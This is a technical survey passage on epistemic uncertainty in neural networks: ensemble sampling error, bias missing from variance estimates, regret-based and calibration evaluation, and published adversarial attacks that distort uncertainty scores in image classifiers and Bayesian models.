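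Most language models learn from text that does not come in pairs, and popular uncertainty scores use only the model's own answers. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove that such scores work when each question has exactly one correct answer. The model's error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its prediction from the truth, is then −log p(correct answer), and high entropy always means a large error. For example, if the model assigns 50% probability to each of two answers, its error is 1 bit whichever is correct.

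The proof fails once a question has several correct answers. For any prediction over K answers, the true distribution might equal the prediction, so the error is zero, or it might put all its weight on the answer the model considers least likely. That answer has a predicted probability of at most 1/K, so the error is at least log K. No score computed from the prediction alone can distinguish these cases. Ensembles have the same problem. If each network is certain of a different answer, the ensemble's mutual information is at its maximum, but its average prediction is exactly right when all the answers are equally common.

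To measure the error, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer distributions, which they estimated from how often the relevant facts occur together in text. For a request to name a princess in the film *Frozen*, for example, counts of 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna give probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. On such questions, the existing scores detected errors little better than chance. The counts substitute for repeated labels but are weaker evidence, because how often a fact appears in text may differ from how often well-informed people would give it as an answer.

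## Errors in epistemic uncertainty estimates and how they are tested

An ensemble's epistemic variance can be wrong because the ensemble is too small, because its networks all make the same mistake, or because they all learned from the same data. Training more networks reduces only the error that comes from a small ensemble. Researchers usually test the estimates indirectly, for example by checking whether they help detect unfamiliar images, but a method that does well in one test often does badly in another. Calibration tests with one label per input can reveal errors in the mean prediction but not in the variance.

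### Too few networks

Retraining a network gives a slightly different model each time. *Uncertainty Quantification of Machine Learning Models* (Sluijterman, 2025) attributes this mainly to the random starting weights and the random order of the training batches. An ensemble of M networks is therefore a sample from all the models the procedure could produce, and the variance of its outputs is only an estimate of the variance across all those models. If the outputs for an input roughly follow a bell curve, the standard error of this estimate, as a share of the true variance, is about √(2/(M−1)).

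| Networks | Relative standard error | Middle 95% of estimates, as multiples of the true variance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 0.12 to 2.8 |
| 10 | 47% | 0.30 to 2.1 |
| 50 | 20% | 0.64 to 1.4 |
| 200 | 10% | 0.81 to 1.2 |

Errors of this size also affect rankings. Suppose the true variance is twice as large for one scan as for another, and the errors for the two scans are independent. Variance estimates from five networks would then put the scans in the wrong order about 26% of the time, and estimates from 50 networks less than 1% of the time.

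Small ensembles also underestimate the variance if the program divides by M, the number of ensemble members, instead of M − 1. For the outputs 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, dividing by 5 gives a variance of 0.08 and dividing by 4 gives 0.10.

The formula is too optimistic when a few networks differ sharply from the rest. If 95% of trained networks would output 0.5 for a scan and the other 5% would output 0.9, there is a 77% chance that all five networks in an ensemble output 0.5, which would make the estimated epistemic uncertainty zero.

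### Mistakes that all the networks share

Even an infinitely large ensemble can be wrong. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026) explain why with the bias–variance decomposition. Suppose an outcome y has true mean f and noise variance σ² at some input. Let f̂ be the prediction of one trained network, and f̄ the average prediction over all possible training sets and random starts. Then

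E[(y − f̂)²] = σ² + (f − f̄)² + Var(f̂).

The noise σ² is aleatoric. The squared bias and the variance are epistemic because both measure how far the network is from the truth. A similar decomposition holds for every strictly proper scoring rule.

The variance has two parts of its own. With D for the training set,

Var(f̂) = E[Var(f̂ | D)] + Var(E[f̂ | D]).

Jiménez and colleagues call the first term *procedural* uncertainty, which comes from random initial weights and batch orders, and the second *data* uncertainty, which comes from training on one dataset rather than another. An ordinary ensemble trains every network on the same data, so its variance contains only the procedural part. The variance also omits bias, because an error shared by all the networks does not make their predictions differ.

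Bias that is missing from the epistemic estimate can be counted as aleatoric noise instead. Many regression networks output a mean f̂ and a variance s², and are trained to minimise the average of (y − f̂)²/(2s²) + ½ log s². For a given f̂, the best s² is the average squared error, σ² + (f − f̂)², where f is the true mean and σ² is the true noise variance. If σ² is 0.01 and the predicted mean is off by 0.3, the estimated aleatoric variance is 0.10, and 90% of this comes from the network's own error. Regularisation can make the problem worse, because it makes the networks' predictions more similar and often increases their bias.

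Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this on artificial data from a curve that oscillates quickly with little noise on the left and changes slowly with a lot of noise on the right. As a reference, they drew 20 training sets and trained ten networks on each. On the left, an ordinary ensemble missed the oscillations and overestimated the noise, and its networks' predictions differed little.

The table gives averages over the test inputs. The paper compares bias directly with variance, but the two have different units, so this report squares the bias. Squaring the average errors understates the average squared bias.

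| Method | Epistemic variance, 100 examples | Squared bias, 100 examples | Epistemic variance, 500 examples | Squared bias, 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (200 networks) | 0.041 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| Ensemble on resampled data | 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Dropout | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.038 | 0.008 | 0.030 |
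| Deep evidential regression | 0.003 | 0.072 | 0.013 | 0.028 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.016 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.1 | 0.032 | 0.38 | 0.017 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.2 | 0.018 | 0.49 | 0.013 |

With 100 examples, five of the eight methods had a squared bias larger than the variance they reported. On average, both ensembles reported less than a fifth of the reference variance. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Laplace approximation reported roughly 50 and 100 times the reference variance, probably because they approximated the posterior badly. These two results do not fit the paper's statement that all the methods fall below the reference, and they make its advice to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds unsafe for some Bayesian methods. Its advice to check for bias separately on held-out data is sounder.

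A second experiment predicted the logarithm of the duration of New York taxi trips. The researchers divided 1.2 million trips into 100 separate training sets and trained five networks on each. The total variance was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was procedural and 0.0033 came from the data. An ordinary ensemble gave an estimate of 0.0083, which is close to the procedural part but only 64% of the total, so leaving out the data variance caused a moderate underestimate.

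With exact Bayesian inference and a correct prior, the posterior variance accounts for bias on average, so "fundamentally incomplete" is too strong a description of this case. Suppose a coin's probability of heads, θ, is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and a learner with a Beta(1,1) prior sees eight tosses. The posterior mean has an average squared error of 0.0167, of which 0.0133 is variance and 0.0033 is squared bias. The average posterior variance is also 0.0167, so it includes the bias. The two are equal on average over coins drawn from the prior, but not for each coin. The equality is not guaranteed when the prior is wrong or the computation is poor, and both are likely with neural networks.

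### Uncertainty that shrinks when it should grow

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) tested two expectations about epistemic uncertainty. It should fall as the training set grows, and it should rise with the number of parameters, because a larger model can fit the same data in more ways. They measured mutual information in ensembles of ten networks and in dropout networks, varying the sizes of the networks and the training set.

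Fellaji and Pennerath found that larger networks had less epistemic uncertainty on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, uncertainty was also low for large networks trained on few images, where the researchers had expected it to peak. In an ensemble of convolutional networks, it rose until the training set reached about 1,000 images, then began to fall. For large networks with little data, epistemic uncertainty was worse than random guessing at separating CIFAR-10 images from pictures of house numbers. The same happened for small networks with a lot of data, which Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain.

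The expectation that epistemic uncertainty falls with more data is better founded than the expectation that it grows with more parameters. In exact Bayesian inference, more data cannot raise the mutual information on average over the datasets the model predicts. There is no similar guarantee for adding parameters. If the prior shrinks the weights as a layer widens, the network approaches a fixed Gaussian process, and its uncertainty should level off rather than grow.

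*On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes these errors to poor approximation of the posterior rather than to the use of mutual information as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. It trains ensembles with an added penalty, the *conflictual loss*, and reports that this restores both expected patterns without reducing accuracy, calibration or the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

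Kirsch (2024) proposes a different cause in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*. He hypothesizes that a wide network averages over many internal parts, so that an ensemble of wide networks behaves like an ensemble of ensembles. If the outputs of single networks have a variance of 0.08, the averages of separate groups of ten networks have a variance of only 0.008. As the groups grow, the disagreement between their averages disappears, although the networks within each group disagree as much as before. Kirsch confirmed this by dividing 24 image classifiers into groups of different sizes. He also reports that splitting large models into different sub-models recovers some of the lost uncertainty, which supports his hypothesis about wide networks.

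Kirsch also cites the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which he says all starting weights lead to the same trained function. This is true only under extra conditions, such as an initial output of zero. In the standard theory, part of the random initial function remains after training, so networks with different starting weights still differ away from the training data. This is the weakest part of his case, and he calls the connection speculative.

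In Kirsch's experiments on MNIST, widening the networks reduced their disagreement but slightly improved the detection of unfamiliar images. Uncertainty estimates can therefore collapse in size and still rank inputs usefully, so a test of ranking alone would not detect the collapse.

### Proxy tasks

Most datasets have one label per input, so researchers cannot compare a reported epistemic variance with the true error. They use proxy tasks instead, most often these three:

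- **Out-of-distribution detection:** the score should be higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. The usual measure is the probability that a random unfamiliar input has a higher score than a random familiar one.
- **Active learning:** the program requests labels for the inputs with the highest scores and retrains. The measure is how quickly accuracy improves.
- **Selective prediction:** the model abstains on the inputs with the highest scores. The measure is its average loss on the rest.

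Jiménez and colleagues object that detection results depend on which unfamiliar data the researcher chose, and that selective prediction scores depend on total uncertainty. They also object that a method can do well for reasons unrelated to epistemic uncertainty.

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, make the objection precise by working out the ideal score for each task. They compare these scores with the *regret*, which is how much a prediction's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible expected loss for that input. Under squared error, the regret of predicting probability p when the true probability is θ is (p − θ)².

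| Task | Ideal score for an input |
|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution detection | How common such inputs are in the unfamiliar data, divided by how common they are in the familiar data |
| Active learning | Expected fall in the retrained model's average loss over all inputs |
| Selective prediction | Expected loss of the current prediction, which is the aleatoric part plus the regret |
| Regret task | Regret alone |

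Suppose a network outputs 50% for every scan in the ambiguous and mixed batches of the X-ray example. The expected squared error is 0.25 in both, so selective prediction gives no basis for preferring either batch. The regret is 0 in the ambiguous batch and 0.25 in the mixed one. The ideal detection score doesn't depend on the labels, so it could rank the two batches in either order.

A user may want to limit both the loss and the regret on the accepted inputs. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best rule then accepts an input when (1 − λ)A + λE is below a threshold, where A is the true aleatoric uncertainty, E is the regret, and λ lies between 1/2 and 1. The rule reduces to selective prediction at λ = 1/2 and to the regret task at λ = 1.

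### Ranking methods by regret

Calculating regret requires the true probabilities. Paplhám and colleagues estimated them from repeated human labels in CIFAR-10H, eight image collections known as DCIC, and APPA-REAL, a set of face images with several guesses of each person's age. They ranked fourteen methods by how well each method's epistemic scores ordered the test inputs by regret, and compared this ranking with the rankings from the proxy tasks. In the table, 1 means the same ranking and 0 means unrelated rankings. The DCIC figures are medians over the five collections in which the regret ranking was stable.

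| Regret ranking compared with | CIFAR-10H | DCIC | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regret ranking from another training run | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Detection of similar but unfamiliar images | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Detection of very different images | 0.04 | – | 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The DCIC benchmark does not divide unfamiliar images into similar and very different ones, so it has a single detection figure.

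Two training runs gave almost the same regret ranking on CIFAR-10H, so random variation between runs cannot explain the low correlations there. A method that detects unfamiliar images well may therefore be poor at finding its own avoidable errors.

Selective prediction and the regret task gave similar rankings because, on most of these datasets, the inputs with the highest expected loss also had the highest regret. This need not hold for a better model. On Treeversity#6, a DCIC collection of plant images, networks trained on the full spread of human labels had little regret, and most of their expected loss was aleatoric. For these networks, the correlation between the two rankings fell to 0.25.

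The researchers also used the true regret to choose which images to label. On DCIC this worked about as well as random choice or worse, and choosing by standard scores such as entropy generally worked better on both DCIC and APPA-REAL. Regret measures the error on one input, whereas a useful label improves predictions for many. An unusual scan may have a large regret, but labeling it may do little to improve predictions for other scans.

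On CIFAR-10H, the true aleatoric and epistemic components have a correlation of 0.87, so even perfect estimates would be strongly correlated. This casts doubt on a 2024 benchmark by Bálint Mucsányi and colleagues, which found that most methods' aleatoric and epistemic scores are strongly correlated and concluded that the methods fail to separate the two.

Regret-based evaluation has two limitations. First, the human label shares are noisy. With 50 labels and θ = 1/2, the standard error is 0.07, so a perfect prediction would appear to have an average squared error of 0.005. This apparent error is larger with fewer labels per image. Second, the regret ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so a method could do well even if its variances were far too small.

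### Calibration error in small samples

Calibration tests check the value of a probability as well as its rank, but their results depend heavily on the amount of data. The usual *expected calibration error* sorts predictions into bins and averages the absolute difference between the mean prediction and the label frequency in each bin. This error is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated network, because label frequencies vary by chance. In a bin with n labels and true frequency p, the average absolute difference is about 0.8 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

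Suppose a network is perfectly calibrated and all its predictions are close to 50%. With 400 test inputs in ten equal bins, its expected calibration error would be about 0.06. With 10,000 inputs, it would be about 0.013 in ten bins and 0.04 in 100 bins. Fewer bins reduce this sampling noise but can hide real errors that cancel within a bin.

The problem is worse for second-order predictions, which need bins for the spread as well as the mean. With ten levels of each, there are 100 bins. Covering every combination of outputs from ten networks, each rounded to ten levels, would require ten billion bins.

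A model with a low calibration error may still not be useful. Schneider and colleagues prove that no measure of expected calibration error can always rank models by their average value for yes-or-no decisions. In the mixed batch, a network that outputs 50% for every scan has a calibration error of 0. A second network that outputs 90% for the scans that need a cast and 10% for the others has an error of 0.1. With a treatment threshold of 50%, the second network makes the right decision on every scan, while the first is wrong on half of them.

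### A calibration test for credal sets

A credal set is *valid* if it contains the true probabilities for the input. Checking this directly would require repeated labels for the same input, so *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues, 2025) tests the weaker condition that some weighted average of an ensemble's predictions is calibrated, where the weights may vary by input. The true probabilities are always calibrated, so if no such average is calibrated, some of the credal sets do not contain the true probabilities.

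The test has four steps:

1. On separate data, train a small network to choose the weights for each input. Its loss combines an ordinary score, such as squared error, with an estimate of the calibration error.
2. Apply the weights to the test inputs and calculate the calibration error of the resulting predictions.
3. Draw new labels at random from these predictions and recalculate the error. Repeating this 100 times shows how large the error would be by chance if the predictions were calibrated.
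4. Reject the ensemble if the real error is larger than 95% of the simulated ones.

The test allows for chance variation because the simulated errors come from the same number of inputs. An earlier version, in *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (2022), used the same weights for every input and simulated the chance errors with randomly sampled weights. On simulated data, the new test's false rejection rate was closer to the intended 5%, but it sometimes exceeded 5% when the small network failed to find the best weights.

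The results on real images show that a raw calibration error can be misleading. On CIFAR-10, the test rejected a dropout network with an error of 0.042 but did not reject an ensemble with an error of 0.121. For the ensemble, 95% of the simulations with perfectly calibrated predictions gave a larger error.

On CIFAR-100, the test rejected all six models under a measure based on squared differences, but only two under one based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In all 24 tests on the two datasets, the plain average of the predictions gave the same result as the learned weights, so in practice the test gave no more information about these ensembles than an ordinary calibration test of their average.

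Passing the test is weak evidence that the credal sets contain the true probabilities. Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge this, calling calibration necessary but not sufficient. Suppose a model gives every scan in the mixed batch the credal set from 0.4 to 0.6. The true probabilities are 0 and 1, so no set contains them. The model should still pass, because 1/2 lies in every set and predicting 1/2 for every scan is calibrated.

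### Epistemic calibration and its limit

Hoarau's *expected epistemic calibration error* tests second-order distributions. It groups test inputs for which the networks in an ensemble give similar outputs. In each group, it calculates the average squared difference between the networks' outputs and the frequency of the positive label. This should equal the ensemble's variance.

The two differ only by (r − m)², where m is the mean output, so the criterion cannot detect a wrong spread. The table shows the criterion applied to the X-ray example, where r = 1/2 in both batches.

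| Reported distribution | Average squared difference from r | Reported variance | True variance, ambiguous batch | True variance, mixed batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weight on 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Half on 0, half on 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both distributions pass in both batches, although each is correct in only one.

Hoarau proves that if the criterion holds, the reported variance doesn't help to predict a single label once the mean is known. A correct variance does help to predict whether two labels for the same input agree. For example, when the mean is 1/2, the probability that two doctors agree about a scan is 1/2 + 2 · Var(θ).

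Hoarau turned MNIST and CIFAR-10 into yes-or-no tasks, such as telling cats from everything else. Most neural methods had an error of 0.00 on MNIST. Because the metric squares the error of the mean, the mean can be off by 0.07 even when the score rounds to 0.00. On CIFAR-10, dropout and a similar method called DropConnect did best. Among the methods that suit the criterion, random forests, which average many decision trees, did worst.

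Some of the high scores probably come from the grouping. Suppose one network outputs 0.4 and 0.6 for two scans, and another outputs 0.6 and 0.4. If the scans are in the same group, each network averages 0.5, so the squared difference doesn't include their disagreement, but the average reported variance is still 0.01. The metric then gives an error of 0.01 even if r is exactly 1/2.

This effect would explain an odd result on MNIST. A method based on nearest neighbours had an accuracy of at least 99% and an ordinary calibration error of 0.01, but its epistemic calibration error was 0.14, which is too large to plausibly be an error in the mean. Hoarau created this method's second-order distribution by adding random noise to each prediction, and such noise averages out within a group. He included the method only as an illustration and expected it to do badly, but its score mostly reflects the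 grouping.

With two independent labels per input, the criterion could instead compare the reported variance with the average of (Y₁ − m)(Y₂ − m), the product that Johnson and colleagues use to correct their confidence intervals. A network that put all its weight on 1/2 would then fail in the mixed batch, and one that split its weight between 0 and 1 would fail in the ambiguous batch. This matters in practice because the variance reported by their ensemble on CIFAR-10H was only about a quarter of its actual squared error.

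## Adversarial attacks on uncertainty estimates

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that alters a model's output. Most such attacks aim to change the predicted label. Attacks on uncertainty change the network's estimated confidence, and can do so without changing any labels. In published tests, barely visible changes have made networks more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Epistemic uncertainty scores from dropout and Dirichlet networks gave little protection, while ensembles withstood the smallest changes better than single networks did.

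A second-order output gives attackers an additional target because they can change its uncertainty without changing the predicted probability. Suppose a network outputs Beta(5,5) for an X-ray scan, and a clinic sends a scan to an expert whenever the output's standard deviation exceeds 0.1. Here it is 0.15, so the expert sees the scan. If an attacker alters the scan so that the output becomes Beta(50,50), the standard deviation falls to 0.05 and the expert never sees it. The predicted probability is 50% in both cases, so someone who checked only labels and probabilities would not notice the attack.

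### False confidence and needless alarms

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), Ledda, Angioni and colleagues define the attack as an optimisation problem. For an input x and an uncertainty score U, the attacker looks for a change δ that makes U(x + δ) as small or as large as possible, subject to ‖δ‖ < ε. The limit ε keeps the change hard to notice. For images, it usually caps either the change in any single pixel value or the Euclidean length of the whole change.

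An *overconfidence attack* lowers the uncertainty score, so that the system accepts errors and unfamiliar inputs that a person should have checked. An *underconfidence attack* raises it, so that people waste time checking sound predictions or stop using the system. Ledda and colleagues ran only overconfidence attacks, but they give an example of the harm each kind could do. Operators of a crowd-counting system could trust a count that bad weather has made too low, and false alarms about tumour outlines could add to hospital doctors' work.

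Attackers also differ in what they know. In a *white-box* attack, they have the network, including its weights. In a *black-box* attack, they can only submit inputs and see the resulting labels.

### What counts as a wrong estimate

An ordinary adversarial attack succeeds if it turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. Attacks on uncertainty scores can't be judged this way, because nobody observes the true values of the scores. Ledda and colleagues instead judge a score by how strongly it correlates with errors, and count an attack as successful if it breaks this correlation. Their definition misses some harmful attacks. For example, if an attacker halves the score of every input, the correlation stays the same, but a system with a fixed threshold accepts many inputs that it should have sent to a person.

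One could instead compare the scores before and after the change. If doctors would give the same answers about the altered scan, its θ is the same, so its medical content doesn't justify a large change in the reported uncertainty. This comparison requires no labels, but it doesn't show which of the two scores is wrong. A network could also reasonably treat an altered scan as unfamiliar and report more uncertainty. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) consider both views in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* and argue that a network should ignore changes that mean nothing to a person.

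### Selective risk

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, use selective prediction to measure how much an attack damages uncertainty estimates. In selective prediction, a system answers only the inputs it is most confident about. *Coverage* is the share of inputs it answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers.

Suppose a network makes ten predictions, eight right and two wrong. At first, the two wrong predictions have the lowest confidence. An attacker then gives them the highest confidence without changing any prediction.

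| Coverage | Selective risk before | Selective risk after |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 40% |
| 80% | 0% | 25% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Average over all ten levels | 3% | 49% |

Accuracy is 80% both before and after the attack, so monitoring accuracy would not reveal it. If the system chose at random which inputs to answer, its expected selective risk would be 20% at every coverage. After the attack, choosing inputs by confidence is therefore worse than choosing them at random.

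### Spoiling the order without changing an answer

Galil and El-Yaniv tested such an attack on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The attack lowers the model's confidence in correct predictions and raises it in wrong ones, without changing any predicted label. The attacker therefore needs the correct label of each image, or a good substitute, such as the output of another accurate model. An attacker with a simpler goal does not need the correct labels. For example, someone who wants to bankrupt a lender could raise the model's confidence in every loan approval and lower it in every refusal.

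The table gives the average selective risk in white-box tests. The column headings give the largest change allowed to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. ResNet50 and MobileNetV2 are standard image classifiers. The last two columns are calculated from each model's error rate e. The average is e if the predictions are ranked at random, and e + e·ln(1/e) if they are ranked in the worst possible order.

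| Model and confidence score | No attack | Change of 0.0005 | Change of 0.005 | Random order | Worst order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, softmax | 7.0% | 26.9% | 55.5% | 24% | 58% |
| Ensemble of ten ResNet50 networks, softmax | 6.3% | 13.4% | 51.1% | 22% | 56% |
| MobileNetV2, softmax | 9.0% | 37.7% | 62.5% | 28% | 64% |
| MobileNetV2, entropy with dropout | 9.5% | 34.3% | 62.3% | 28% | 64% |
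| MobileNetV2, variance with dropout | 12.0% | 37.1% | 62.4% | 28% | 64% |

The larger change brought every model close to the worst possible order. With EfficientNetB0, another classifier, a user who kept only the 20% most confident predictions would have received almost only wrong answers. A change of 0.005 is slightly more than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. A change of 0.0005 is about an eighth of a step, so rounding the pixels to whole steps would undo it. The results for the smaller change therefore apply only to attackers who can alter the pixel values after the system has read the file.

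Black-box attacks were weaker but still harmful. Galil and El-Yaniv chose the changes using ten other networks as stand-ins for the target. A change of up to 0.005 raised EfficientNetB0's average selective risk from 6.9% to 18.5%, and a change of up to 0.05 raised it to 30%, compared with 22% for ranking predictions at random.

They also successfully attacked SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output trained to decide which inputs to reject. In one version, the error rate among accepted CIFAR-10 images rose from 0.7% to 8.3%, although overall accuracy stayed at 93.5%.

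### Are second-order scores harder to move?

The MobileNetV2 rows are directly comparable because they use the same network with different scores. The variance across dropout runs is an epistemic score, and the attack damaged it about as much as it damaged softmax confidence. In both dropout rows, the attacker had targeted only the softmax confidence of the network without dropout. The likely reason is that both scores depend on how far an image is from the boundary between two classes. Near the boundary, confidence is low and small differences between runs change the prediction, while far from it, confidence is high and all runs agree, so an attack that moves an image towards or away from the boundary changes both scores.

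Ensembles gave some protection, mainly against the smaller change. With a change of 0.0005, the average selective risk was 26.9% for a single network, and 17.7%, 15.5% and 13.4% for ensembles of three, five and ten ResNet50 networks. With a change of 0.005, most of this advantage disappeared. The attack also worked in black-box tests, where the attacker used substitutes for the ensemble's own networks. For an ensemble of five, a change of 0.005 raised the average selective risk from 6.4% to 18.2% when the substitutes had different architectures, and to 27.9% when they were other ResNet50 networks. Separately trained networks share many weaknesses, so one change can mislead them all without making them disagree.

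Ledda and colleagues concluded the opposite about ensembles, calling them the least robust method they tested. They ran white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers, changing the images by up to eight brightness levels. Under the largest changes, the variance fell to about 10⁻⁶ for an ensemble of five and about 10⁻⁴ for networks trained with dropout.

The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because they made different comparisons. Galil and El-Yaniv compared ensembles with single networks and measured the order of the scores, whereas Ledda and colleagues compared ensembles with dropout and measured how far the variance fell. The final standard deviations were roughly 0.001 for ensembles and 0.01 for dropout, and a system would probably accept either as near certainty. Dropout may have kept more variance because it switches off a different random set of units in each run,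 while the attacker knows all five networks of an ensemble exactly.

In another test, Ledda and colleagues mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100 and altered the unfamiliar ones. As the changes grew, the methods began to reject familiar images before unfamiliar ones, and dropout tended to be the most robust.

They also attacked a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel of a photograph. Its uncertainty is normally high along the edges of objects, and an attack that minimised the variance was less effective there than elsewhere. A stronger attack pushed every pixel towards the most common class, usually the background, and reduced both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty throughout the image. This attack is meant to erase the object from the segmentation map, so it changes the predicted classes as well as the uncertainty. The only published evidence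 for it is two example images.

### Making unfamiliar images look familiar

An attacker may want a system to accept an input that belongs to none of its classes. Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, tested networks trained on handwritten digits with letters, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 with house numbers. The networks rejected an image if no class had a probability of at least 0.9. The white-box attacks changed pixel values by up to 0.1 for letters and 0.016, or about four brightness levels, for house numbers.

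| Method | Letters rejected, no attack | Letters rejected, attack | House numbers rejected, no attack | House numbers rejected, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | 98% | 78% | 100% | 72% |
| DUE | 69% | 1% | 95% | 81% |
| SNGP | 80% | 17% | 90% | 2% |
| Ensemble | 44% | 26% | 53% | 43% |

DUQ measures the distance from an input's features to the centre of each class, while DUE and SNGP end in a Gaussian process. These designs should make a network less confident on inputs far from its training data. The attack defeats them by changing the features of a house-number image so that they lie close to one of the training classes.

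The ensemble row isn't comparable with the others, because Zeng and colleagues used a weaker, single-step attack on ensembles. With a larger change, the ensemble rejected 76% of house numbers, more than without any attack. This suggests that the single step overshot, not that the ensemble was robust. The ensemble also accepted more than half of the unaltered letters.

### Attacks on Dirichlet networks

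Zeng and colleagues measured the confidence of a single prediction, whereas Kopetzki and colleagues attacked a second-order score directly. Their main score was the *differential entropy* of the Dirichlet distribution, which is higher when the distribution is more spread out. They tested Posterior Networks, the 2019 version of Prior Networks, the evidential network of Sensoy and colleagues, and a network trained on an ensemble's predictions.

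The table shows how well the score separated CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. The changes had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the image, shifts each pixel value by about two brightness levels.

| Network | No attack | Underconfidence attack on familiar images | Overconfidence attack on unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
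| Posterior Network | 87 | 30 | 34 |
| Prior Network | 62 | 14 | 15 |
| Trained on an ensemble | 87 | 29 | 26 |
| Sensoy and colleagues | 88 | 25 | 48 |

Every score under attack was below 50, so the networks were usually more uncertain about the familiar images than about the unfamiliar ones. Changes of the same length did less harm when the familiar images were handwritten digits and the unfamiliar ones were Japanese characters. Three of the four networks still scored above 80 under both attacks, but the score for Sensoy and colleagues' network fell from 81 to 35 under the overconfidence attack.

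Kopetzki and colleagues also tested whether certainty still indicates a correct answer during an ordinary attack on the predicted label. On CIFAR-10, their measure fell from at least 93 to between 8 and 38. Much of this fall reflects lower accuracy, because a score unrelated to correctness would average a value equal to the accuracy, which was between 12% and 54% under attack. But all four networks scored below their own accuracy, so they tended to be more certain of wrong answers than of right ones.

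Kopetzki and colleagues conclude that none of these networks can detect a label attack, whichever uncertainty score is used, but their own results include exceptions. On handwritten digits, Prior Networks reached a detection score of 97, where chance is 50. On CIFAR-10, the mutual information of Posterior Networks reached 81 for the largest changes, while their differential entropy scored only 31. In the published version (2021), Kopetzki and colleagues still describe the estimates as not robust for detecting attacks. They did not test an ordinary classifier or ensemble for comparison, so their study shows that Dirichlet scores are fragile but not that they are more fragile than softmax confidence.

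### When an ordinary attack gives itself away

Some defences assume that a network's uncertainty estimates will be higher for adversarially altered inputs. Ledda and colleagues describe an early detector that used dropout variance to catch 96% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner then designed an attack that fooled the classifier while keeping the variance low. It evaded the detector 98% of the time, although it required much larger changes to the images.

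Recent results conflict on whether attacks that target only the predicted label raise or lower uncertainty. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested three strong attacks on CLIP across 16 datasets, with changes of at most one brightness level. On most datasets, both accuracy and entropy fell, so the model became more confident as it made more mistakes. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) found the opposite in a small demonstration. Its dropout network classified a clean image correctly with low uncertainty, but two kinds of attack produced wrong labels with much higher uncertainty.

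Uncertainty first rises and then falls as an attack proceeds. Suppose an attack on a two-class classifier lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.5 and then to 0.01. The entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit at the decision boundary, then falls to 0.08 bits. Uncertainty is still high if the attack stops just past the boundary, but if it continues, the classifier makes a confident prediction of the wrong class. High uncertainty can therefore reveal a weak attack, but low uncertainty is no evidence that an input is unaltered.

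### Attacks on Bayesian models

In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) designed attacks that can change a Bayesian model's average prediction, its entropy or its whole predictive distribution. They trained a small Bayesian neural network on handwritten digits and used letters as the unfamiliar images. Image changes with a Euclidean length of 0.5 almost removed the difference in entropy between digits and letters. Raising the entropy of digits was easier than lowering the entropy of letters. Entropy here measures total uncertainty, so the experiment does not show how much the epistemic part changed.

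Arce and colleagues' linear regression example shows when epistemic uncertainty is hard to manipulate. The model has two inputs and a known noise variance of 1, so its predictive variance is 1 plus an epistemic term that grows with distance from the training data. With n training examples drawn from a standard normal distribution, this term is roughly |x|²/(n + 1), where |x| is the input's distance from the centre of the distribution. To raise the total variance to 4, an attacker would have to move the input about 5.7 units from the centre when n is 10, and about 46 units when n is 700. Arce and colleagues found that small changes could not reach a target of four times the variance, even with ten examples. Deep networks lack this protection, because small changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in a network's internal features.

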